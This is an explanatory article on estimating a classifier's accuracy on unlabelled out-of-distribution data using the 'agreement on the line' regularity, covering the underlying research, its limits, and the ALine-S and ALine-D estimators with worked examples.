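# Agreement on the line: estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels

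## How can a classifier's accuracy be estimated on data nobody has labelled?

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported an empirical regularity among neural network classifiers that can be used to estimate their accuracy on unlabelled data. The pattern appears when a large collection of classifiers is tested on two sets of data, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source. For many kinds of change between the sources, the rate at which two classifiers make the same prediction on the new data is close to a linear function of that rate on the original data. Nearly the same function relates the classifiers' accuracies on the two sets. Counting identical predictions doesn't require correct answers, so when the pattern holds, the function can be fitted to the agreement rates and then used to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new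 data from its accuracy on the original data.

Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labelled examples they held back from training. A label is the correct class as recorded by a person or some other trusted source. The measured accuracy is a sound estimate for new data from the same source, but not necessarily for data from elsewhere.

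*WILDS* (Koh and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks for data shifts that arise in real use, includes a task on lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients. The classifier has to tell whether a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a scanned microscope slide contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, and hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan tissue. Earlier work on similar images suggests that staining is the main difference.

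*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports the accuracy of one standard network trained on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. The network classified 96.6% of 33,560 other patches from those hospitals correctly, but only 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the two hospitals not used in training. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in this benchmark, so random guessing would score 50%.

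Now suppose another hospital is considering the same network. It has plenty of slides, but no pathologist has labelled the patches in them. The 96.6% figure is of little help, since the network's accuracy there might be closer to 79%, 67% or some other value.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and a held-out part of them is labelled. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a changed source, and here they have no labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that address this problem, defines the task as estimating a trained model's accuracy on an unlabelled OOD set, given a labelled ID set. Some methods produce only a score that rises and falls with accuracy, which is enough to rank models but not to decide whether any of them is good enough to use. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu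 and colleagues, 2024) places the task between ordinary testing, which needs labelled OOD data, and the study of a model's general properties when there are no OOD data.

No method works for every possible shift in the data, so each one relies on an assumption about how models behave when the data shift. The assumption behind agreement on the line came from an earlier observation about accuracy.

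### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how a model's OOD accuracy relates to its ID accuracy. Existing theory bounded the difference between the two by a measure of distance between the data sources. Such a bound gives a range of possible OOD accuracies around the ID accuracy, which widens as that distance grows, but it does not predict where in the range a given model will fall.

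Miller and colleagues trained many models on data from one source, tested each on a labelled ID set and a labelled OOD set, and plotted each model as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. They used more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The models included modern image networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines, and they varied in size, training time, optimisation method and amount of training data.

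The OOD sets were of four kinds. Some were reproductions, for which researchers had repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Some came from a different benchmark with the same classes. Others were made by altering existing images, for instance by adding simulated fog. The rest were from practical applications, and were satellite photographs from later years and pictures from wildlife cameras at new sites. On most of the OOD sets, the points fell close to a straight line.

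| Kind of change | ID data and OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) and CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Reproduction | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Other benchmark | CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| Artificial | CIFAR-10 and the same images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Artificial | Rendered household objects, then new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
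| Application | Satellite images, then later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Application | Wildlife cameras, then new sites (networks pretrained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Application | Wildlife cameras, then new sites (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the points' variation that the fitted line explains. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means the line fits no better than a flat one through the average. Models can lose accuracy under the shift even when R² is high. In these experiments, the lines mostly ran below the diagonal where ID and OOD accuracy are equal, so models were less accurate OOD, but their ID accuracy predicted the size of the drop.

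Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend in raw percentages has to bend somewhere. Miller and colleagues applied the probit transform to both axes, which makes the straight lines clearest. The probit of a rate is the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The transform stretches the scale near the top, where the last few errors are generally thought the hardest to remove, so the four points from 95% to 99% cover about the same distance as the twenty-five from 50% to 75%.

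On the new scale the relation is

probit(OOD accuracy) = slope × probit(ID accuracy) + intercept,

and the inverse transform turns the result back into a percentage. For the move from CIFAR-10 to another reproduction, CIFAR-10.1, Baek and colleagues later fitted a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.64. Multiplying by the slope and adding the intercept gives about 1.17, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 88%. The same steps take a network from 90% to about 81%. Two networks that stand five points apart on familiar images should therefore stand about seven apart on the new ones.

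The line is useful because it depends little on the particular model. When Miller and colleagues changed a network's size or the strength of its regularisation (a penalty that discourages overly complicated fits), the network moved along the line. The same happened when they stopped training early or trained on random subsets as small as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They conjectured that, for several of these data shifts, a single slope and intercept predict OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for every model trained in the standard way on ID data alone. The restriction to ID data matters because networks first trained on a different, broader dataset sometimes followed the common line and sometimes a line of their own, as the two wildlife rows suggest.

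The tissue patches are an exception. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained large when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Baek and colleagues reported an R² of 0.263 on this dataset. ID accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of OOD accuracy in the case that most plainly shows why a hospital would want an estimate. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can also destroy the trend or even reverse it, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse on OOD data.

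Where the line holds, a developer who knows its slope and intercept can estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, which takes only ID labels to measure. But fitting the slope and intercept directly requires the true OOD accuracies of several models, and measuring those takes OOD labels. Checking that the points lie on a line also takes OOD labels. A developer who has them hardly needs the line, since a random sample of 1,000 labelled inputs already measures an accuracy near 80% to within about two and a half points either way. Accuracy on the line, by itself, helps a developer choose among models, because the model with the best ID accuracy also has the best OOD accuracy, but it isn't enough to estimate what that OOD accuracy is.

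### Agreement in place of accuracy

There is a quantity that resembles accuracy and takes no labels. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same prediction. In symbols, for models h and h′ and inputs x from some source,

accuracy of h = share of inputs with h(x) = y, where y is the true class;

agreement of h and h′ = share of inputs with h(x) = h′(x).

Agreement is calculated like accuracy, but with the second model's prediction in place of the true class. If two tissue classifiers give the same answer on 870 of 1,000 patches, their agreement is 87% and their disagreement is 13%, whatever the patches contain.

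Without further assumptions, the rate at which two classifiers agree only loosely constrains their accuracy. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never fail on the same input. Researchers have still tried for two decades to estimate error rates from disagreement, with results ranging from a one-sided bound to something close to an equality.

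In 2004 Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, worked out what disagreement guarantees when there are just two classes. Let e_x be the probability that a freshly trained model gets input x wrong. Two independently trained models disagree on x when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e_x(1 − e_x). Now average over inputs, and write d for the disagreement rate and e for the error rate. Because the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, d is at most 2e(1 − e). Solving for the error gives

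e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

A disagreement rate of 18%, for example, implies an error rate of at least 10%. The same algebra gives an upper limit of 90%, which is too high to be useful. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that the error rate is low. Madani and colleagues give the example of a learner that always outputs the same class. Its copies never disagree, but its error rate can be anything.

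The bound applies to OOD data as well as to ID data, because its derivation treats each input separately and makes no assumption about where the inputs came from. Madani and colleagues studied a related problem in active learning, where the learner picks which examples get labelled and so ends up with a training set much harder than the data it will be used on. Testing on held-back parts of such a training set overestimates the error. On all the datasets they tried, an estimate from disagreement between two models, each trained on half of the labelled examples, came closer to the true error. With ordinary random training sets, the estimate fell below the error of those two models, as expected of a lower bound.

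In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers of the same type on separate halves of a dataset, until each fitted its own half without error. The agreement between the two on fresh in-distribution data roughly equalled their accuracy. This held for neural networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class version of it, for kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks. It also held for classifiers with high error rates.

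In practice, two models that were each right half the time on a ten-class problem agreed with each other about half the time. Agreement could easily have been much lower, if their errors had been independent, or much higher, if similar training had led them to make similar mistakes.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that agreement between models equalled accuracy on average over the test set, but not on individual inputs. On some inputs, models agreed more often than they were right, and on others less often, and the differences roughly cancelled out. They therefore rejected the explanation that every model gets easy inputs right and guesses at random on hard ones. That explanation predicts equality on every input: with ten classes, a model guessing on a hard input would match the true class one time in ten and another guessing model one time in ten. They also warned that the equality degrades on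 OOD inputs and so is less helpful for estimating errors there.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) avoided splitting the training data in two, which makes both models worse and uses up labels that could have gone into training one good model. They trained both models on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. In one set of experiments with networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, such models disagreed almost as often as they were wrong, though one might expect them to be near copies. Models that differed only in their starting weights had an average test error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of inputs. For models that differed only in the order of the examples, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Pairs that shared neither training data nor starting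 weights had an error of 33.6% and a disagreement of 34.8%, so sharing the data made the estimate less precise, but only by a few points.

They also experimented with shifted data, using PACS, a collection of images that shows the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the twelve combinations of training style and test style. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. This is encouraging, but without labels a user cannot tell whether disagreement roughly matches error for a new combination.

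### Why the two can be equal

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the equality must hold under calibration, the property that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. The proof has four steps.

1. Run the same training procedure a great many times with different random choices. Let p_k(x) be the share of the resulting models that predict class k for input x. For each input these shares add up to 1.
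2. Pick two of the models at random. Both predict class k with probability p_k(x)², so they agree on x with probability equal to the sum of p_k(x)² over all classes. The mean of this sum over all inputs is the expected agreement.
3. Pick one model at random. If the true class of x is y, the model is right with probability p_y(x). The mean of this over all inputs is the expected accuracy.
4. Assume that the shares are calibrated: among all the inputs for which a share q of the models predicts class k, class k is the true one in a fraction q. Each of these inputs adds q² to the expected agreement through class k. To the expected accuracy it adds q if k is the true class and nothing if it is not, which on average makes q × q. The contributions match for every q and every k, so the totals match too.

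Suppose that on some group of patches, 80% of the trained models predict tumour and 20% predict normal tissue. Two random models agree on such a patch with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80% of these patches contain tumour, a random model is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.68. The two probabilities match because a second model's prediction has the same distribution as the true label within the group. The proof applies this argument to each group, so the equality can hold overall even though it fails on individual patches.

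The theorem applies to any type of model and any source of randomness, and the test data may differ from the training data as long as calibration holds on the test data. A weaker condition, calibration on average over the classes, is also enough. When calibration is imperfect, the difference between expected error and expected disagreement is at most a measure of calibration error that Jiang and colleagues define. The bound is loose. For the networks that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error was about 0.098 and the actual difference was 0.030.

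The theorem concerns averages over many trained models, so it does not explain why a single pair gave nearly the right answer in practice. Jiang and colleagues found that the figures vary little from pair to pair, but left the reason as an open question.

### The trouble with assuming calibration

The theorem applies only if the shares are calibrated on the OOD data, and checking this requires the true classes. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the approach circular for this reason. A user who has OOD labels can check calibration but could also use them to measure the error directly, while a user without labels has to assume calibration. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper.

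Kirsch and Gal also rewrote the proof in a few lines, and their version makes plain what agreement measures. The sum of p_k(x)² is the accuracy the models would have if their own votes were the true class frequencies. It is a prediction the collection of models makes about itself. The true classes appear nowhere in it, so when the link between votes and truth changes, agreement does not register the change. The patches with an 80% vote for tumour show how far the two can separate:

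| Patches in the group that contain tumour | Expected agreement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 65% | 68% | 59% |
| 50% | 68% | 50% |
| 30% | 68% | 38% |

The bottom row uses numbers from an example in Kirsch and Gal's note. At a new hospital, a different stain could produce any of these rows without changing the models' votes.

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They computed three measures of calibration error, starting with the inputs on which the networks disagreed least and gradually adding those on which they disagreed more. On both datasets, all three errors rose with disagreement, and they were higher overall on CINIC-10. Calibration also worsened with disagreement on ImageNet and PACS. It was therefore weakest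 on the inputs where a user most needs the accuracy estimate to be right.

This shows that calibration cannot serve as a guarantee for OOD data. Disagreement and error still often move together, though. In Kirsch and Gal's own plots, error rose almost in proportion to disagreement as they included more inputs that the models disagreed on, with a roughly constant offset between the two. The calibration measures meanwhile kept getting worse, so they do not explain this pattern.

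An offset of this kind rules out taking agreement as the accuracy estimate, but a method that only needs a regular relation between agreement and accuracy can still work. Baek and colleagues took this second approach and looked at how agreement and accuracy each change from ID to OOD data. They compared networks of different architectures as well as copies of the same one. For pairs with different architectures, agreement does not equal accuracy even on ID data.

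## What happens when pairs of models are compared on old and new data?

Baek and colleagues compared hundreds of independently trained neural networks on more than 20 shifts, eight of which make up the main study. Three of the eight use reproductions of earlier datasets: CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-V2 for ImageNet. Two add simulated fog or snow to CIFAR-10 images. The other three come from practical applications: satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013 followed by ones from 2016 to 2018, pictures from wildlife cameras at new sites, and the tissue patches from new hospitals.

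For seven of these shifts, the networks came from the collection that Miller and colleagues had built. There were 467 for CIFAR-10, in three dozen architectures (arrangements of layers and connections), 161 for the satellite photographs, 157 for the wildlife pictures and 269 for the tissue patches. For ImageNet, the researchers used 49 ready-made networks from public software libraries. All of these benchmarks have labels for their OOD data, so the researchers could draw the accuracy line and check whether it matched the agreement line, which can be drawn without those labels.

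Each of their plots has two sets of points. A blue point shows one network's ID and OOD accuracy, as in the plots of Miller and colleagues. A pink point shows how often a pair of networks agree, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical axis. If two networks agree on 9,000 of 10,000 ID images and on 1,620 of 2,000 OOD images, their pink point is at 90% across and 81% up.

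The 467 CIFAR-10 networks form 108,811 possible pairs. To keep the plots readable, the researchers showed only as many randomly chosen pairs as there were networks. They applied the probit transform to both agreement and accuracy.

### Three properties

Baek and colleagues summarised what they saw in three statements, which together define agreement on the line:

1. When OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy, with an R² of at least 0.95, OOD agreement is also close to a linear function of ID agreement.
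2. When both relations are this strong, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. When the accuracy relation is weak, with an R² of 0.75 or less, the agreement relation is weak too.

The table gives the fitted values, with accuracy first and agreement second in each cell. The last column, calculated from the slopes and intercepts, shows the OOD rate, as a percentage, that corresponds to an ID rate of 80% on each line.

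| OOD data | Slope | Intercept | R² | OOD rate at an ID rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 / 0.857 | −0.216 / −0.205 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 68.9% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 | 64.0% / 68.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 / 0.972 | −0.309 / −0.274 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 68.7% / 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 / 0.870 | −0.228 / −0.239 | 0.995 / 0.996 | 68.2% / 68.9% |
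| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 / 0.766 | −0.289 / −0.266 | 0.974 / 0.974 | 63.8% / 64.8% |
| Satellite images | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 73.8% / 75.2% |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 / 0.411 | −0.037 / −0.094 | 0.738 / 0.424 | no useful line |
| Tissue patches | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 | no useful line |

On the first six shifts, both lines fit very well. At an ID rate of 80%, the lines are within about two percentage points of each other on five of the six shifts. But the agreement line is above the accuracy line on all six at this rate, so anyone who used it in place of the accuracy line would slightly overestimate accuracy on the new data.

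The tissue patches have two nearly equal slopes, 0.373 and 0.381, but neither line describes its points. Similar slopes therefore mean little unless R² is high. On the wildlife pictures, the slopes are far apart and the agreement points are even more scattered than the accuracy points. (Here Baek and colleagues fitted one line to all 157 networks, 81 of them pretrained, whereas Miller and colleagues had fitted separate lines to pretrained and other models, so the R² values of the two studies differ.)

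A user who has only the agreement points, and finds them on a tight line, can infer that accuracy is on a line too if weak accuracy lines always come with weak agreement lines. A strong agreement line would then rule out a weak accuracy line. The finding that strong accuracy lines come with strong agreement lines does not justify this inference, because a strong agreement line might also appear without a strong accuracy line. In the main study, the evidence that weak accuracy lines come with weak agreement lines is from just two shifts, the wildlife pictures and the tissue patches.

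The additional shifts cover some of the range between strong and weak. They include all 19 artificial alterations in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches, and ImageNet photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. Baek and colleagues say they chose the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.75 only to sort the eight main shifts, and that the pattern is a matter of degree, with the two lines closer together when the R² values are higher.

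In one comparison, Baek and colleagues deliberately varied the strength of the relation by adding different kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy follows a line more closely when the noise has the same correlations between pixels as the images than when it is independent from pixel to pixel. With the same networks, Baek and colleagues found that this is also true of agreement.

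The researchers also tested reading comprehension, a task with no fixed list of classes, in which a model answers a question by picking out a span of words from a passage. The usual score, F1, measures how far the model's words overlap with those of the correct answer. To measure agreement between two models, the researchers treated one model's answers as correct and scored the other's against them, then swapped the roles and took the average. They did this for 99 language models, with Wikipedia passages as ID data and Amazon product reviews as OOD data. R² was 0.89 for the ordinary score and 0.94 for agreement, so in this case the agreement line makes the relation look a little tighter than it is.

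### How closely the slopes match

The two slopes in each row of the table differ, so Baek and colleagues tested whether the choice of models could explain the differences. For each of the six shifts with strong lines, they drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models, fitted both lines to every subset and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope. They then took the interval covering 95% of these differences. If it includes zero, the results are compatible with equal slopes.

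Drawing models rather than pairs was sensible, since one unusual network affects every pair it belongs to.

The interval included zero for five of the six shifts. It ran from −0.046 to 0.017 for CIFAR-10.1, from −0.042 to 0.030 for the satellite images, and from −0.072 to 0.061 for ImageNet-V2, where it was widest. Only the interval for CIFAR-10.2, from −0.120 to −0.030, excluded zero. On that shift, the agreement line was steeper than the accuracy line in nearly all of the subsets.

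This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem, because subsets of ten models give wide intervals, which can include zero even when the slopes differ by an amount that matters. A slope difference of 0.07, just inside the interval for ImageNet-V2, changes the OOD rate by about two percentage points at an ID rate of 80%. The test also leaves out the intercepts, which account for nearly all of the difference between the two lines for the satellite images.

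On CIFAR-10.2, the accuracy and agreement lines are 4.4 points apart at an ID rate of 80%, even though the R² values of 0.999 and 0.996 are among the highest in the table. For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives a loss of 16 points on this shift, while the agreement line gives a loss of just under 12. A user without labels would have no way to detect this underestimate, because the agreement points lie almost perfectly on their line.

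### Pairs whose agreement differs from their accuracy

The match between the lines would be trivial if agreement always equalled accuracy, because the pink points would then fall among the blue ones and one line would fit them all. Jiang and colleagues had found that agreement nearly equals accuracy for two networks of the same architecture trained with different random seeds. But the pools in the 2022 study contain many pairs whose agreement differs from their accuracy, and these pairs are also on the line.

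For some pairs, agreement cannot equal average accuracy. Suppose one network classifies 95% of the ID images correctly and another 75%. The better network must be right where the other is wrong on at least 20% of the images, so they can agree on at most 80%, which is below their average accuracy of 85%. A pool of networks with different architectures and training times has many such unequal pairs.

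Agreement also falls on the line between checkpoints of a single network, which are copies of its weights saved partway through training. Baek and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the training data and saved a checkpoint every five passes. These checkpoints share the same starting weights and early training, so they are far from the independent runs in the calibration theorem.

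The agreement and accuracy lines match even when the networks are not highly accurate. High accuracy does bring agreement and accuracy themselves closer together, because accuracy is agreement with a perfect classifier. If one network in a pair is nearly perfect, the pair's agreement will be close to the other network's accuracy. Baek and colleagues looked at every pair of the 467 CIFAR-10 networks and found that agreement was closer to average accuracy for the better pairs. But when they coloured the agreement points by the pair's average ID accuracy, the weak pairs followed the same line as the strong ones.

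What the matching lines do imply is a fixed relation between the two differences, ID and OOD. For a pair of networks, let the gap be their average accuracy minus their agreement, with all rates on the probit scale. If both lines have slope a and intercept b, then

average OOD accuracy = a × average ID accuracy + b,

OOD agreement = a × ID agreement + b.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the intercept:

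OOD gap = a × ID gap.

Suppose the lines have a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.21, roughly the values for CIFAR-10.1, and two networks are each right on 93% of the ID images and agree on 90% of them. The probits are 1.48 and 1.28, so the gap is about 0.19 ID and about 0.17 OOD. In percentages, the lines give an OOD accuracy of 85% and an OOD agreement of 81%. Using agreement to estimate accuracy would therefore be wrong by three points on the ID images and four on the OOD images, even though both lines hold exactly.

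Baek and colleagues plotted the two gaps for 468 random pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, with CIFAR-10.1 as the OOD data. The points formed a narrow line, as the equation requires. Most pairs had gaps that were not close to zero, and some ID gaps were larger than 1. A gap of 1 on the probit scale is the distance between an accuracy of 93% and an agreement of 68%. For pairs like these, agreement by itself is a very poor estimate of accuracy.

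The equation also implies that, for the pairs Jiang and colleagues studied, an ID gap of zero gives an OOD gap of zero. So if agreement equals accuracy on ID data, which a developer can check with labels, it should equal accuracy on OOD data too, as long as both lines hold and match. Baek and colleagues suggest that this may be informative about calibration on such shifts, since calibration on the ID data would then be enough for agreement to equal accuracy on the OOD data.

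This does not fully answer Kirsch and Gal's objection that the calibration argument is circular. Without OOD labels, a user must assume that the accuracy line matches the agreement line, just as the earlier method had to assume calibration. But the user can check part of the new assumption by looking at whether the agreement points fall on a line. If they are scattered, as they are for the tissue patches, the user can discard the estimate.

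### Other kinds of model

Miller and colleagues had found that much older methods fall on the same accuracy line as neural networks, and Baek and colleagues asked whether this is also true of agreement. They used CIFAR-10 and the version with fog, and compared pairs of models within each of these families:

- linear models on raw pixels, such as logistic regression, which add up weighted pixel values;
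- nearest neighbours, which take a vote among the most similar training images;
- kernel machines, which weigh training images by a measure of their similarity to the new one;
- random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees;
- AdaBoost, which takes a weighted vote among many simple classifiers;
- random features, which train a linear classifier on top of features computed with random weights.

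The accuracies of all the families, including neural networks, fell on one line. Only the neural networks had an agreement line with the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. In several of the older families, the agreement points also formed a line, but with a different slope and intercept.

A straight agreement line is therefore not enough. A line fitted to a pool of random forests might fit well and still have the wrong slope. Whether the line can be used also depends on the kind of models in the pool, and the user needs experience with similar models to judge this.

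Accuracy alone cannot determine the agreement line. Two identical copies of a random forest agree on every input, ID or OOD, however accurate they are, so their accuracies can lie on the accuracy line while their agreement stays at 100%. For the lines to match, the predictions of different models have to diverge by the right amount on the new data. The predictions of separately trained neural networks did this on many shifts. Baek and colleagues called the result unintuitive, since there was no prior reason to expect agreement and accuracy to be connected this way.

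The original study repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10.2 and, with fewer model families, on the satellite images. Neural networks again had the agreement slope closest to that of the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2, the slope for random-features models was also close, so the split between neural networks and other models was already not perfectly sharp in that study.

Baek and colleagues nevertheless concluded that something special about neural networks makes the two lines coincide, but later work revised this. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, proved that random-features models for predicting numbers can have error and disagreement lines with the same slope, though not always the same intercept. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reported matching lines for linear classifiers trained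 on the fixed features of a pretrained network. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, found them even in plain linear classifiers on simulated data.

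## How is the estimate computed?

Baek and colleagues built two estimators on the matching lines. ALine-S, the simpler one, applies the fitted agreement line to a model's ID accuracy. ALine-D also directly uses how often that model agrees with the others on the OOD data. Both need at least three models trained for the same task, a labelled ID set held out from training, and an unlabelled OOD set. They use only the models' predicted classes, not their confidence scores.

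### From predictions to a line

1. Run every model on both sets and store its predictions.
2. Compare the ID predictions with the labels to get each model's ID accuracy.
3. For every pair of models, count the identical predictions on each set to get an ID agreement and an OOD agreement.
4. Apply the probit transform to all of these rates.
5. Fit a straight line to the agreement points, with ID agreement on the horizontal axis and OOD agreement on the vertical axis.
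6. Check the line's R², and stop if it is low.
7. Otherwise, use the line to estimate each model's OOD accuracy.

Only the first step takes much computing. A pool of n models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but each model needs to run only once on each set, and comparing stored predictions takes little computation.

The fit in step 5 is ordinary least squares. It picks the slope a and intercept b that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

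[probit(OOD agreement) − a × probit(ID agreement) − b]².

Step 6 has no natural cut-off for R². *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* sets aside every shift on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, and reports the errors on those shifts separately. For linear classifiers trained on pretrained image features, ALine-S's estimates were off by an average of 57% of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, where R² was 0.85. The average error was 4.7% on the altered CIFAR-10 images for which R² was above 0.95.

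However, the error does not shrink steadily as R² approaches the cut-off. On CIFAR-100 images altered to look as if seen through rough glass, R² was 0.93 and the error was 63%. On the tissue patches, R² was only 0.59 but the error was 6.4%. A low R² is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate, though the estimate may still be close. A high R² does not guarantee a good estimate either, as the gap between the two lines on CIFAR-10.2 shows.

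### ALine-S

The first estimator treats the agreement line as if it were the accuracy line:

probit(estimated OOD accuracy) = a × probit(ID accuracy) + b.

The inverse transform then turns the result into a percentage.

In this invented example, three models have ID accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85%, with probits of 1.645, 1.282 and 1.036. The table gives their agreements, with probits in brackets.

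| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 91% (1.341) | 79.5% (0.824) |
| Models 1 and 3 | 86% (1.080) | 73.0% (0.613) |
| Models 2 and 3 | 84% (0.994) | 70.7% (0.545) |

The least-squares line has a slope of 0.807 and an intercept of −0.259. The three points lie almost exactly on it (R² above 0.999). For model 1, multiplying 1.645 by the slope and adding the intercept gives 1.07, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 86%. The same steps give 78% for model 2 and 72% for model 3.

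Model 1's ID accuracy of 95% is higher than any of the ID agreements, so its estimate extrapolates beyond the points used to fit the line. Such extrapolation is common, because two good models that make different mistakes agree less often than either is right. An error in the slope therefore matters most for the best models in the pool.

It is easy to leave out one of the transforms by mistake. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies both estimators to networks adjusted on unlabelled OOD inputs. Its printed listing of ALine-S multiplies the slope by the ID accuracy instead of its probit. Following the listing literally would give 69% for model 1 instead of 86%.

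### ALine-D

ALine-S uses a model's OOD predictions only to fit the line. If one model disagrees with all the others unusually often on the OOD data, its points are below the line, but its estimate is still the value on the line. ALine-D accounts for these deviations.

To see how, write u for the probit of a model's ID accuracy and v for the probit of its unknown OOD accuracy. For models i and j, write s for the probit of their ID agreement and t for the probit of their OOD agreement. If both models are on the accuracy line, so is their average:

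(v_i + v_j)/2 = a × (u_i + u_j)/2 + b.

If the pair is on the agreement line, which has the same slope and intercept, then t_ij = a × s_ij + b, and so b = t_ij − a × s_ij. Putting this into the first equation gives

(v_i + v_j)/2 = t_ij + a × [(u_i + u_j)/2 − s_ij].

Everything on the right-hand side can be calculated without OOD labels. The brackets contain the pair's ID gap, which is its average accuracy minus its agreement on the ID data. The equation multiplies this gap by the slope and adds the result to the pair's OOD agreement, which replaces the fitted intercept.

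Each pair gives one equation of this kind, which fixes the average of two unknowns but not how they differ. With only two models, there is a single equation for two unknowns, and a single agreement point, through which any number of lines could pass. Three models have three pairs, which is just enough. If m_ij stands for the right-hand side of the equation for models i and j, then

v_1 = m_12 + m_13 − m_23,

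and the other two unknowns follow in the same way. From four models upwards there are more equations than unknowns, and they usually conflict slightly. ALine-D then takes the values of v that fit all of them best, again by least squares.

In the invented example, models 1 and 2 have an average ID accuracy of 1.463 on the probit scale and an ID agreement of 1.341, so the gap is 0.122. Multiplying this gap by the slope and adding the OOD agreement of 0.824 gives m_12 = 0.923. The other two values are m_13 = 0.823 and m_23 = 0.677. The estimate for model 1 is therefore 0.923 + 0.823 − 0.677 = 1.07, or 86%, as before. The estimates for models 2 and 3 also match those from ALine-S to within a tenth of a percentage point.

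### Where the two estimators part

The estimators agree here because the three points are so close to the line. If the OOD agreement of models 1 and 3 were 71% instead of 73%, with everything else unchanged, the new line would have a slope of 0.861, an intercept of −0.339 and an R² of 0.955, so it would still pass a check at 0.95.

| Estimated OOD accuracy | ALine-S, before | ALine-D, before | ALine-S, after | ALine-D, after |
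|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (95% ID) | 85.8% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Model 2 (90% ID) | 78.1% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Model 3 (85% ID) | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% |

With ALine-S, the change affects the estimates only by making the line steeper. Model 1's estimate rises slightly as a result, although the model now agrees less with model 3. ALine-D lowers the estimates for models 1 and 3, the two that disagree more. It raises model 2's estimate by almost two points, although none of that model's agreements have changed. Model 2's estimate has to rise to satisfy the equations it shares with models 1 and 3, because their estimates have fallen.

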